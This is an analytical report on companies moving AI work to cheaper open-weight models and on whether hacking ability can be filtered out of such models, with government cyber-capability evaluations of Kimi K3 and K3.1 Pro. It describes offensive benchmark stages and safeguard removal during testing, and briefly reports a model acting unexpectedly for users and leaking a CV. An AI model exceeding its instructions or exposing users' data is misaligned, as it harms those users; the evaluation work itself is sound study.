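A ticket in the wrong queue might take someone a few minutes to fix, so each sorting error would probably cost less than $8.40. A wrong figure in a contract or a flaw in a payment system could easily cost more. If the cheaper model made one extra error per 1,000 tasks instead of one per 100, the company could tolerate an average cost of $84 per error.

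### Tasks with rare but costly errors

The definition of a simple task is hardest to apply when nearly all the errors are trivial but a few are very serious. Suppose a gas supplier uses a cheap model to sort customer messages. One message in 10,000 reports a smell of gas, and the model sends a fifth of those to the billing department. These mistakes lower its overall accuracy by only 0.002 percentage points, but if the supplier gets a million messages a month, 20 reports of a possible gas leak go to billing each month.

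If those mistakes cost an average of $10,000 each, and the stronger model would have made none of them, the expected loss would be 20 cents per message, more than twice the 8.4 cents that routing saved in the worked example.

An ordinary test is unlikely to reveal the problem. If a company tests a model on a random sample and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about three divided by the sample size, at the usual 95% confidence level. So 300 correct answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 correct answers in a row.

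The supplier would do better to separate the dangerous cases from the rest. It could collect or invent several hundred messages about gas leaks and test the model on those alone. It could also add a rule that sends any message mentioning a smell of gas straight to a person, regardless of the model's output. Handling the remaining messages would then meet the definition of a simple task.

AT&T, the American telecommunications company, has people oversee every new automated workflow at first, Gillin (2026) reports in *AT&T uses agentic AI to reinvent business processes from the ground up*. AI agents can work alone only after their accuracy reaches the mid- to high-90% range and the risk is acceptable. Employees can build agents for their own use, but workflows that affect customers must pass security, privacy and compliance reviews.

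The accuracy requirement would not be enough without the separate judgement about risk, because it doesn't measure how serious the errors are. A workflow that handled 100,000 cases a month with 96% accuracy would get 4,000 wrong, whether those errors were minor delays or serious mistakes.

### How AT&T divides its work

AT&T is the most detailed public example of a large company moving work to cheaper models. It processes about 45 billion tokens a day, so paying $1 less per million tokens would save it $45,000 a day, or about $16 million a year.

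*Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI*, a New York Times report (Tan, 2026), describes how AT&T had used models from Anthropic and OpenAI for customer service, call transcription and coding. As costs rose, its chief data and AI officer, Andy Markus, looked for alternatives. The share of work on open models has grown quickly since then, though the published figures don't all measure the same thing.

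Dow Jones, in *Why AT&T is Betting Big on Open-Weight AI*, and Tan both interviewed Markus about the whole company. PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* (2026) summarises The Information's interview with Mark Austin, a vice president who oversees the AI that employees use. Lee's *미 기업들, 비용 줄이려 개방형 AI모델로 돌아서* (2026), published in a Korean newspaper, is one summary of a later Financial Times report.

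| Date in 2026 | Share on open models | What the share covers | AT&T's plan | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 20% | the company's AI use | | Tan |
| 12 August | about 25% | the company's AI use | 70–80% over time | Dow Jones |
| 20 August | 40% | employees' queries | 60–70% in the coming years | PYMNTS |
| 7 September | 40% | the company's AI use | perhaps 60% in the coming months | Tan |
| 27 September | about 40% | the company's AI work | 70% within a year | Lee |

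The two August figures are only eight days apart, so they probably differ because they cover different work. The figure for employees' queries excludes much of the automated work that AT&T's systems do in the background. The company-wide share seems to have doubled between May and September.

The work AT&T has moved to open models fits the definition of a simple task fairly well. Dow Jones reports that these models now do all of AT&T's summarising and analysis of customer service call transcripts. The company is also adapting open-weight models to transcribe calls and help with customer service.

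Fine-tuning can enable a cheaper model to do some specialised work, even in a less obvious area such as network management. AT&T customised an open model, OTel, with telecommunications data, and the model now supports agents that look for the underlying cause of network faults. This work takes skill, and a wrong answer could prolong an outage, but the inputs are narrow and AT&T has plenty of examples to train on. The Financial Times reports AT&T's view that open models fine-tuned on its own data can match or beat closed ones at particular tasks.

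AT&T uses models including Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Nvidia's Nemotron. Dow Jones reports that Markus has experimented with Chinese models, but Tan and PYMNTS report that the company does not use them in its operations. AT&T's savings therefore don't depend on the Chinese models that lead the field.

### What AT&T's savings figures measure

AT&T's executives have given three different figures for the savings.

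The highest savings figure, 80% to 90%, comes from the Dow Jones interview and describes what AT&T saved in certain applications when it replaced a closed model with an open one. A tenfold price gap between two models would produce a saving of that size, and the gaps between large closed models and small open ones are often wider.

PYMNTS reports that AT&T saved up to 56% on coding and some other advanced tasks. AT&T used routers built with LiteLLM software to judge how complex each request was and send the easier ones to cheaper models. The saving is smaller because the difficult requests still go to expensive models. At the invented prices in the worked example, a company would save 56% by routing two-thirds of its tasks to the cheaper model.

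Austin said quality fell by only 2%, but the report does not explain how AT&T measured it. If the figure means that 2% of routed answers contained new, uncaught mistakes, a cost of $4.20 per mistake would wipe out the saving at the prices in the worked example. If it means that all the answers were slightly less polished, AT&T might lose nothing.

Tan makes the broadest claim, that AT&T was saving up to 80% on AI costs compared with earlier in the year. This figure is unlikely to describe the whole company's bill. If AT&T moved 40% of its work and saved 90% on that work, its total bill would fall by 36%, assuming the work it moved had cost as much per unit as the rest. An overall cut of 80% would need other large savings, such as lower prices from closed developers. The words "up to" suggest that 80% was the best result in some part of the business.

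AT&T's budget plans also suggest a more modest overall effect. According to The Information's *AT&T is Using Open Source Models to Curb Anthropic Bills*, the company aims to keep employees' spending on Anthropic and OpenAI models flat over the coming years. It expects usage to keep growing and wants cheaper models to handle the increase.

Some of the savings may come from AT&T's hardware. The company can run open models in its own data centres instead of renting cloud capacity, and Dow Jones reports that this cuts costs further. Few smaller companies have that option. All the figures come from AT&T executives, and the company has not published the test results behind them.

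### Other companies' bills

The dating app Tinder's AI spending rose from an annual rate of about $1 million in January 2026 to $10 million by July, according to the Financial Times report. Its chief technology officer, Vinay Kuruvila, did not want another tenfold rise, and Tinder began moving some requests from non-technical users to open-weight models.

According to Machine Heart's summary, Kuruvila thinks current frontier models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable are good enough for about 90% of Tinder's tasks. If open-weight models reach that level, he sees no reason to pay more for closed ones. Tinder has so far moved only part of its work to open-weight models.

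Routing alone would not bring Tinder's costs back down to the January rate. A saving of two-thirds, as in the worked example, would cut a $10 million bill to about $3.3 million, still more than three times that rate.

Uber also reduced its cost per AI request by 34% and its cost per session by 52%, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. Its total cost has stayed about level since March because usage kept rising. Hosted open-weight models were only one of several changes Uber made, so the savings can't all be attributed to them.

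Model costs affect companies that sell AI products more strongly. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, once had a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service) of about 50%. By June it had fallen to minus 50%, which means Harvey was spending $1.50 on direct costs for every dollar of revenue. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the margin became positive again after Harvey built a model on Kimi K3. Legal work is not simple, and mistakes can be costly, but lawyers normally read a draft before they rely on it. Serving only lawyers also keeps the range of inputs narrow enough to make fine-tuning worthwhile.

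Spending also suggests that companies are moving high-volume work to open-weight models first. In August, these models processed 56% of the tokens passing through the software company Vercel's gateway but accounted for only 14% of estimated spending (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*).

A company that only wants cheap ticket sorting could use either an open-weight model or a small closed one such as GPT-6 Luna, since a router can send simple tasks to either kind. *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* reports that speakers at a September conference held by The Information credited lower bills to cheaper releases from Anthropic and OpenAI as well as to open models.

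Open weights matter more to a company that wants to fine-tune a model freely or keep its data on its own machines. Markus told Dow Jones that AT&T considers open models essential because they give it more control over its data and intellectual property, so an equally cheap closed model would not be a full substitute for AT&T.

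## Why many companies kept paying more, and how far they have switched

In 2025, most companies did not move to cheaper models as soon as they appeared, even though these models can do a lot of routine work. Nagle and Yue documented this pattern in November of that year and estimated how much money customers could have saved.

### The puzzle in 2025

Their data came from OpenRouter, which sells access to both closed and open models. They recorded daily usage and prices from May to September 2025, when OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the inference market.

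Closed models cost about six times as much per token on average as open ones, yet they processed about 80% of the tokens and took in about 96% of the revenue. (Nagle and Yue's summer averages, $1.86 and $0.23 per million tokens, work out to a gap of about eight times.) Open models scored about 90% as high as closed ones on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. In the first half of 2024, an open model took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed model's GPQA score, and a year later it took 13.

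A customer who needs the best available model has a reason to pay for those weeks. But many customers were paying more for closed models that open ones had already overtaken. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 far more than Alibaba's open model Qwen 3 235B, even though Qwen scored higher on GPQA (75% against 67%) and on a coding test (52% against 46%), and cost $0.18 per million input tokens against $2.00 for GPT-4.1.

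Nagle and Yue used a simulation to estimate the cost of such choices. For each closed model in use each week from June to August, they looked for an open model that was both cheaper and better on a benchmark. If they found one, they moved all the closed model's tokens to it; otherwise they left its usage unchanged. They repeated this with four benchmarks and three rules for choosing among suitable open models (the best, the cheapest and the best value). In the median case, total spending on OpenRouter fell by 70.6%. The average benchmark score rose by about 14%.

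### Where the $24.8 billion comes from

The best-known figure in the paper is an estimate that customers worldwide could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025. Nagle and Yue took an estimate of $8.6 billion for the market in the first half of the year, from the investment firm Menlo Ventures. They assumed exponential growth, which gave $35.1 billion for the whole year, and multiplied by the saving on OpenRouter:

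$35.1 billion × 70.6% = $24.8 billion

Other estimates of the market and other matching rules gave results from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. The calculation treats OpenRouter's customers as typical of all customers, which Nagle and Yue call a very strong assumption. They think it makes the estimate too low, if anything, because people who choose a marketplace with many models are probably more willing than most to try open ones.

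However, the market estimate may be too high. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts all enterprise spending on deploying generative AI in 2025 at $33 billion, a total that seems to include applications as well as model access. The two figures may cover different customers, but each $10 billion cut from the market estimate lowers the estimated saving by about $7 billion.

The simulation also assumes that the new model would use as many tokens as the old one, but some open models use many more. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, notes that Kimi K3 produced about 130 million output tokens on a standard set of tests, compared with 63 million for the median model. If a model is six times cheaper per token but needs twice as many tokens, it is only three times cheaper to use.

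In *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Nagle acknowledged to Eastwood that the estimate leaves out the cost of switching too. It also omits any benefit from fine-tuning an open model, which would favor switching.

Some customers could have cut their bills without open models, by moving from an old closed model to a newer one. When Nagle and Yue ran the simulation in reverse, moving users of open models to the cheapest closed model at least as good, total spending rose by only 1.0% to 3.5%. They explain that many open models had closed rivals that were cheaper than the popular closed models.

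### What benchmarks miss

Nagle and Yue list about ten possible reasons why many companies kept paying more for closed models, but could not measure how much each one mattered. If customers stayed because open models did worse in practice, that would weaken the premise that a cheaper model is good enough for much business work.

Standard tests can miss qualities such as reliability, tone and a tendency to invent facts. Compared with Claude Opus 5.5, for example, Ergo did far worse on Amazon's own coding tasks than on a public coding test. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in early 2026 that many businesses wanted to switch but found open models too weak on tasks unlike those in their training.

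Other companies report little difference. DevRev, which makes customer support software, built its own benchmark of office tasks, and its chief executive told Gillin that open-weight and frontier models were almost equally accurate. The security company Tanium found that open models matched closed ones on some tasks, according to Kulp. These reports are compatible with Lambert's, because DevRev's examples are customer and employee self-service, which involve a fairly narrow range of requests.

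A comparison of price and test scores also leaves out speed. Taboga reports that Kimi K3 produced 33 tokens a second in July, less than half the speed of Claude Fable 5. The difference would matter to a customer waiting on the phone, but not for sorting documents overnight.

### The work of moving

Before using an open-weight model, a company has to choose it, arrange hosting, test it and perhaps fine-tune it. Tanium's chief technology officer, Harman Kaur, told Kulp that companies face these decisions at the start, before they save any money. The company also has to check that the files come from a trustworthy source and contain no malicious software. Renting the model from a host removes the work of running it, but the company still has to test it.

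Survey evidence supports this explanation. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) presents a survey, conducted for the investment firm a16z, of technology chiefs at 100 of the world's 2,000 largest companies. According to The Decoder, more than a third of the companies preferred closed models. The chiefs cited a shortage of AI staff, the faster improvement of closed models and worries about data security.

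These costs are largely fixed, so they matter most to companies with small AI bills. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI told Kulp that considering an open model becomes "a no-brainer" once a company has plenty of traffic and data from its users. In 2025 many companies were still learning what AI could do for them. SmartBear spent a year and a half learning this before it began looking for savings.

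Switching models also takes work. Developers tailor their prompts to a particular model, and the same instructions may work less well on another. Taboga adds that coding agents come with permissions, links to other software and test suites that someone has to set up again.

For Menlo's *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*, Tully, Das and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 150 technical leaders at start-ups and larger companies. BigDATAwire reports that only 11% of teams had changed provider in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider. Satisfied customers would give the same answers as those who found it too hard to leave, so the survey can't show how much switching costs mattered.

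OpenRouter's customers can change models by altering a name in a request, so the difficulty of connecting to a new supplier can't explain the pattern there. The work of rewriting prompts and repeating tests might explain it, though a large enough saving can outweigh that work. Taboga cites the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

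### Contracts, trust and habit

Banks, hospitals and public bodies often need a supplier that will document how it handles data and accept legal liability. A model downloaded from Hugging Face comes with neither commitment. Taboga considers this lack the main obstacle for a significant group of customers, but neither he nor Nagle and Yue measure how many purchases it prevents.

A host can offer a contract for an open-weight model, so whether a company has a liable supplier depends partly on which host it uses. The rules that make a hospital want a liable supplier may also make it want to keep patient records on its own machines. Kulp reports that open-weight models are more popular in highly regulated industries than elsewhere, the opposite of what one would expect from liability concerns alone.

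Some of the caution is habit. Nagle and Yue cite the old saying that nobody was ever fired for buying IBM, and suggest that buyers now feel the same about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also met managers who wrongly believed that using an open model would expose their company's data to competitors. The evidence that habit plays a part is anecdotal. The a16z survey found that trust in the leading closed laboratories grew over two years, but this may reflect good experience rather than habit.

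### Worries about Chinese models

Most of the open models that beat closed ones in the 2025 comparison were Chinese, and some companies won't use them. AT&T, for example, does not use Chinese models in its operations. Kaur said that Chinese models tend to perform better but that she did not know whether Tanium should offer them to its customers.

One worry about Chinese models is censorship. Their developers train them under a government that restricts political speech, and the models can reflect those restrictions wherever they run. SmartBear's Fitz Nowlan did not think this mattered for the technical tasks he was testing, such as choosing which software tool to use. It would matter more to a news organisation or a school.

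The legal worry is about Chinese laws that require companies to cooperate with state intelligence. These laws mainly affect data that a Chinese company can access. DeepSeek receives an American company's documents if the company sends them to DeepSeek's own service, but not if it runs DeepSeek's weights on an American host. Nagle and Yue found that managers often confused the two arrangements.

Some governments have their own restrictions. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government adopted a similar restriction in July. A US bill to bar federal agencies from using AI from adversary countries had not passed by August 2026. None of these measures stops an ordinary private company from using a Chinese model, but a company that sells to governments has a reason to be careful.

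Security flaws are harder to fix by changing hosts, because some may be in the weights. Moonshot acknowledges that Kimi K3 can make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are unclear, and a company that downloads the model gets this tendency too. Taboga also mentions that an earlier version of Kimi disclosed a user's CV to a stranger. A leak like that may come from the service around the model. If so, a company running the weights itself would avoid it.

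The Chinese origin of some open models can't fully explain why many companies kept paying more for closed ones in 2025. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was also among the open models that beat popular closed ones on price and scores, and its users had no reason to fear Chinese law.

### Reasons to choose open weights besides price

Companies also have reasons to prefer open-weight models even at the same price: they can keep control of their data and are free to fine-tune the models. Control of data matters to AT&T, and Beltagy told Kulp that it also makes financial and healthcare firms especially interested in open models.

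Some executives also want to depend less on their AI suppliers. Nowlan wants to avoid relying on a laboratory that might launch a competing software product. Rajeev Singh, who runs the work management company Smartsheet, sees open models as a hedge against changes in frontier developers' prices, although his company still mostly uses models from Anthropic and Amazon.

Closed models can also become unavailable without warning. In June 2026, American export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 for three weeks. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) tracks usage on Vercel's gateway, which lets software teams reach many models through one connection. Usage of Fable 5 there soon returned to its old level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had not used it before, so many earlier users had evidently switched to something else.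 A company with its own copy of an open-weight model could have kept working through such a suspension.

Taboga compares these customers with the early users of open-source software in the 1990s, who wanted to inspect and repair programs themselves and did not want to depend on one supplier staying in business. He expects these customers to remain a small but important share of buyers, because most companies lack the staff and machines to turn model weights into a working service.

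### The surge in 2026

Use of open models grew quickly on both large platforms that publish usage data. Gillin reports that their share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. In October, heise online (2026) reported that the share had passed 70%.

Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had 62% of the traffic on OpenRouter in one week of January 2026 and 23% in one week of July. The other 77% in July included closed models from other companies as well as open-weight models. Weekly use of the four companies' closed models still rose, from 4.6 trillion tokens to 13.2 trillion, but total traffic grew much faster, from 7.5 trillion to 58 trillion.

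OpenRouter processed 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November, according to its *State of AI 2026* (2026). Agents sent 79% of the tokens that month, up from 19% the previous December. Because agents reread much of their own work, the number of tokens has grown much faster than the number of tasks. Switching models can also raise the count. Kimi K3 used about twelve times as many tokens per request on Vercel's gateway as the older K2.5, partly because people gave it longer jobs.

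Companies switched so quickly that the difficulty of switching seems less likely to have been the main obstacle, at least for users of these platforms. Prompts were no easier to rewrite in August than in January, but open models had improved and AI bills had risen. Among the thousands of teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in four moved at least a tenth of their usage between models. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports that models on the gateway have a half-life of six weeks.

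Worries about Chinese models did not stop these users either. For its July figures, Vercel counted as open-weight only the models of four Chinese companies: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai.

### Why these platforms overstate the shift among large firms

Companies use OpenRouter and Vercel to switch easily between models, so these platforms' customers are more likely than most companies to try a cheap new one. Large firms with strict security requirements often buy directly from a developer of closed models, and those purchases don't appear in the platforms' data.

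Token counts also give the heaviest users the most weight. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that open-weight models processed 29% of Vercel's tokens in June, when only about one in eight of its enterprise customers used one in production. Much of the growth came from consumer products. DeepSeek's share of tokens for personal assistants more than tripled in July, with most of the gain coming from Google's share.

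On the other hand, both platforms miss some use of open-weight models, because they don't record models that companies run on their own machines. That omission matters for a firm like AT&T, but it probably doesn't change the general picture for mid-2026, because people who deal with many companies also saw little use. Scott Likens, the chief AI engineer at the consultancy PwC, told Kulp in August that clients constantly asked about open models but that he did not see them in use at scale. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the expense platform Ramp, called the growth in business spending on them "marginal but meaningful". Vaughan-Nichols reports that Vercel's own chief executive described enterprise adoption as still early.

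Menlo Ventures, which has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter, also finds slower growth among enterprises. It estimates that open models made up 19% of usage in 2026, up from 11% the year before. Its earlier survey found that their share fell from 19% to 13% in the first half of 2025. If the surveys measured the same thing, enterprise use of open models had only returned to its level at the start of 2025.

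Adoption may have sped up since the summer. Databricks, which sells data and AI services to large companies, reported that open-weight models' share of its enterprise customers' tokens rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% by November (Blake, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*). The November figure may be high for large companies in general, because Databricks earns money by hosting open models and its customers tend to build their own AI systems. But it covers the kind of customer Likens and Kharazian were describing and is three months newer than their remarks.

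| Source | Period | Open models' share of usage | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue (OpenRouter) | May–September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
| Vercel | June 2026 | 29% | under 4% |
| Vercel | July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| Vaughan-Nichols (Vercel) | August 2026 | 56% | 14% |
| Menlo Ventures (enterprises) | 2026 | 19% | 4% |
| Blake (Databricks) | November 2026 | 31% | not given |

### Share of tokens and share of spending

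In every row with both figures, open models have a much smaller share of spending than of usage because they are cheaper. Vaughan-Nichols calculates that a token from a closed model on Vercel's gateway cost about 7.8 times as much as one from an open model in August. Of every 100 tokens, 56 came from open models and 44 from closed ones. If an open model's token costs one unit, the 56 cost 56 units and the 44 cost 343, so open models receive 14% of the money.

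Token share gives a rough idea of how much processing customers have moved to open models. Spending share shows where the revenue goes, and therefore how much money developers have for training the next model. Neither share measures the number of tasks or companies involved. Vercel prices every request at the developer's list price, so its spending figures don't reflect private discounts.

From April to June, open models' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway nearly tripled, while their share of spending stayed below 4%. Customers were giving them work that earned very little. In July, their share of spending more than doubled, and over 90% of that growth came from Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, and customers were using them for long agent tasks they had previously given to closed models.

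### How closed developers replied

Closed developers responded to this competition with cheap models of their own. In July, GPT-5-Nano, OpenAI's cheapest model on Vercel's gateway, accounted for 85% of the growth in OpenAI tokens there. The average price of an OpenAI token fell to 58% of its June level, even though list prices barely changed.

The average price across the whole gateway fell 13.6% that month, and Vercel attributes all of the fall to customers' choice of models. The price fell another 23.2% in August, according to *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026).

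A company can cut its bill without changing supplier if that supplier sells a cheap closed model. In July, Anthropic's customers could save little this way. Anthropic's cheapest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, cost about two-thirds of the gateway's average price per token, while GPT-5-Nano cost a sixth and DeepSeek V4 Flash a sixteenth. By December they could save much more, because Claude Haiku 5.5 cost the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

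Prices for the leading models followed a different pattern. In July, OpenAI charged $5 for input and $30 for output for GPT-5.6 Sol, then its leading model. By December it was selling a newer Sol for less than half as much, but it had also introduced GPT-6.2 Astra, a stronger and more expensive model. The price of Anthropic's most expensive public model fell by only a fifth.

### Will the best models keep their high prices?

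Lambert predicted something like this in early 2026. He argued that people who depend on coding agents get more done with a better model, so they will keep paying for the best one rather than settle for one that is good enough. He said he would pay $2,000 a month for the tools he already had. If models stopped getting smarter, he expected the leading laboratories to compete on speed or efficiency instead. They can design the model, the software around it and the machines that run it to work together, which is harder when separate companies supply each part.

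He also expected open models to grow, but as a commodity. Companies would adopt them for narrow tasks at low and predictable prices, and many businesses would share the revenue. He thought that market would eventually be worth more than OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

Vercel's data are a fairly demanding test of Lambert's claim about pricing, because customers of its gateway can change models by editing one line. Anthropic still received 65% of spending on the gateway in July for 30% of the tokens, and its tokens cost on average 4.4 times as much as those of other developers. Menlo Ventures likewise finds that frontier laboratories' share of enterprise AI spending rose from 50% to 69% in a year.

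The strongest evidence against him is the rapid growth in open models' share of spending on the same gateway, from under 4% in June to 14% in August. If a better model adds nothing on more and more tasks, customers will have less reason to pay for one, however large its lead on the hardest work. Tinder's technology chief has said much the same about his own company's tasks.

Coding, Lambert's main example, only partly fits his argument. In July many programmers were paying a high price for the best model, but a good deal of coding work had already gone to a cheap one. Anthropic received more than four-fifths of the money spent on coding through Vercel's gateway that month, while DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the coding tokens.

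## Whether the dangerous abilities can be left out of a business model

The argument's third premise is that the file a business downloads contains abilities useful for serious harm. This would be false if developers could leave those abilities out. Useful skills are hardest to separate from dangerous ones in coding, which is one of the main uses of AI models that companies pay for. Moonshot tried to remove hacking ability from Kimi K3.1 Pro, but by its own measure it removed only a small part. Leaving out dangerous biology looks more feasible, because ordinary office work makes little use of it.

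### Why skill with code is also skill at hacking

A programmer who repairs a flaw and an attacker who uses it both start by finding and reproducing it. The attacker then looks for an exploit, an input that makes the program run the attacker's commands instead of just crashing.

Writing an exploit takes some knowledge that few programmers need, such as how to get past the protections in a modern operating system. A developer could try to leave that knowledge out of a model. But much of exploit writing is trial and error on a program that isn't behaving as expected, and a model that couldn't do that would be bad at debugging.

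Breaking into a whole network takes skills that a coding agent also needs. The model has to run commands, make sense of error messages, remember what it has already tried, and keep going for hours after a plan fails. An agent moving a company's software to a new database needs the same persistence.

Scores for coding and hacking tend to rise together. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published results for seven models from 2025. In the table, SWE-bench Verified measures how well a model fixes reported faults in real software, CVE-Bench measures how well it exploits known flaws in web applications, and Cybench measures how well it solves puzzles from hacking competitions.

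| Model | SWE-bench Verified | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5 | 63.0 | 65.6 | 73.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.2 | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 54.8 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 44.6 | 36.0 | 35.5 |
| gpt-oss | 42.6 | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.4 | 26.7 | 16.7 |

The correlation between the software score and the hacking score is about 0.88 for CVE-Bench and 0.74 for Cybench, where 1 would mean that the points lie on a straight line. The sample is only seven models, and stronger models tend to be better at everything, so these figures don't prove that learning to code teaches a model to hack. One exception to the pattern is OpenAI's gpt-oss, which scored 12 points below DeepSeek V3.1 at fixing software but beat it on both hacking tests. If a gap like that can arise unintentionally, a developer might be able to widen it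 on purpose.

### Kimi K3's hacking ability in July 2026

Kimi K3 at first looked good at coding but much weaker at hacking. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it together in July 2026, a few days before the weights came out, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The main test was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model receives a known flaw and tries to turn it into a working exploit. It gets credit for intermediate stages, such as making the faulty code crash or gaining control over parts of the computer's memory. The last and most serious stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

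Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the leading US models and 24.4% for Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. None of K3's 41 runs reached arbitrary code execution, so its whole score came from partial progress. The leading US models reached that stage in 20 of 41 runs on average. With only 41 runs, K3's true success rate could be as high as about 7%, still far below the US models' 49%.

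The comparison measures ability rather than what an ordinary customer would get, because the institutes switched off the US models' outer safeguards, which are active in the public versions. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, notes that the US models behind the 76.2% average are unnamed.

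The institutes also tested K3 on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. The range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times.

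UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They tested it on a simulated network that was easier to attack than many real ones, because it contained a deliberate route for an attacker, nobody was defending it, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. They called the assessment preliminary because the way Moonshot was hosting K3 limited them to a selection of tests.

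The Decoder suggests that K3 might code well but hack poorly because of its training data. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain plenty of good code but very few exploits. If Moonshot did train K3 on those answers, it would have successfully filtered the training data by accident.

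That explanation depends on an unproven accusation, and K3 wasn't equally good at all kinds of coding. It scored only 13% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests practical work by coding agents, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). K3 may simply have been unreliable at long practical jobs, whether legitimate or criminal.

A separate evaluation by the security company Irregular, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, supports this simpler explanation. Irregular ran K3 on its own machines and tested it on three sets of tasks. Irregular reports that K3 did well on short technical challenges, including some in browser exploitation. K3 was also the first open-weight model to solve any of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025. In open-ended research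 on real targets, it made progress but had no confirmed success.

Irregular found that K3 was further behind the best closed models in staying organised over a long attack and turning partial progress into a result than in basic security knowledge. A developer can filter documents about hacking out of the training data, but the ability to finish a long job comes from general training, and business customers want models that are better at it.

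### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October Moonshot AI released K3.1 Pro, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as K3 with much more post-training. Most of the extra work was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Moonshot used tasks from hundreds of fields and reported gains in all of them.

The model's hacking ability rose steadily along with its other abilities. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot traced the increase to security material scattered through the general text used in the middle stage of training, and to a set of security tasks among the reinforcement learning exercises. Maier writes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack, which seems too generous given those security tasks.

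Moonshot then removed security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It compared the released model with a similar version trained with that data. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. Each model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run arbitrary code. The version trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0%.

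The filter doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19.0%, but an attacker can usually try again. If all the tasks were equally hard and each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be:

success per attempt = 1 − (share still unsolved after three attempts)^(1/3)

This gives about 54% for the unfiltered version and 43% for the released one. An attacker would need 2.4 attempts on average instead of 1.8. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the filtered model may never solve some of them, and the filter would matter more for those. The test may also have been too easy to show the full effect, since the unfiltered version scored close to the maximum.

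Moonshot may have filtered its training data too late to remove more of the model's security knowledge. K3.1 Pro was built from K3, and Maier's summary describes removing data only from the middle and final stages of training. K3.1 Pro therefore probably kept whatever K3 had learned about security in the first and largest stage. To filter that stage as well, Moonshot would have had to pay to run it again.

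The released model was still better at hacking than K3, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would push the limits of what any model could do, which is a weaker goal than making the model harmless. Maier reports the company's statement that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Under that rule, the hacking ability Moonshot is willing to publish rises whenever the closed laboratories release something stronger.

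Scores from Artificial Analysis, which Franzen reports, make it possible to compare K3 with its filtered successor.

| Test | Kind of work | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | coding agents | 13% | 67% |
| AutomationBench-AA | business software | 58% | 73% |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA | security | 58% | 95% |
| Cyber Index | security, several tests combined | 41% | 64% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | difficult academic questions | 47% | 52% |
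| CritPt | physics | 23% | 25% |

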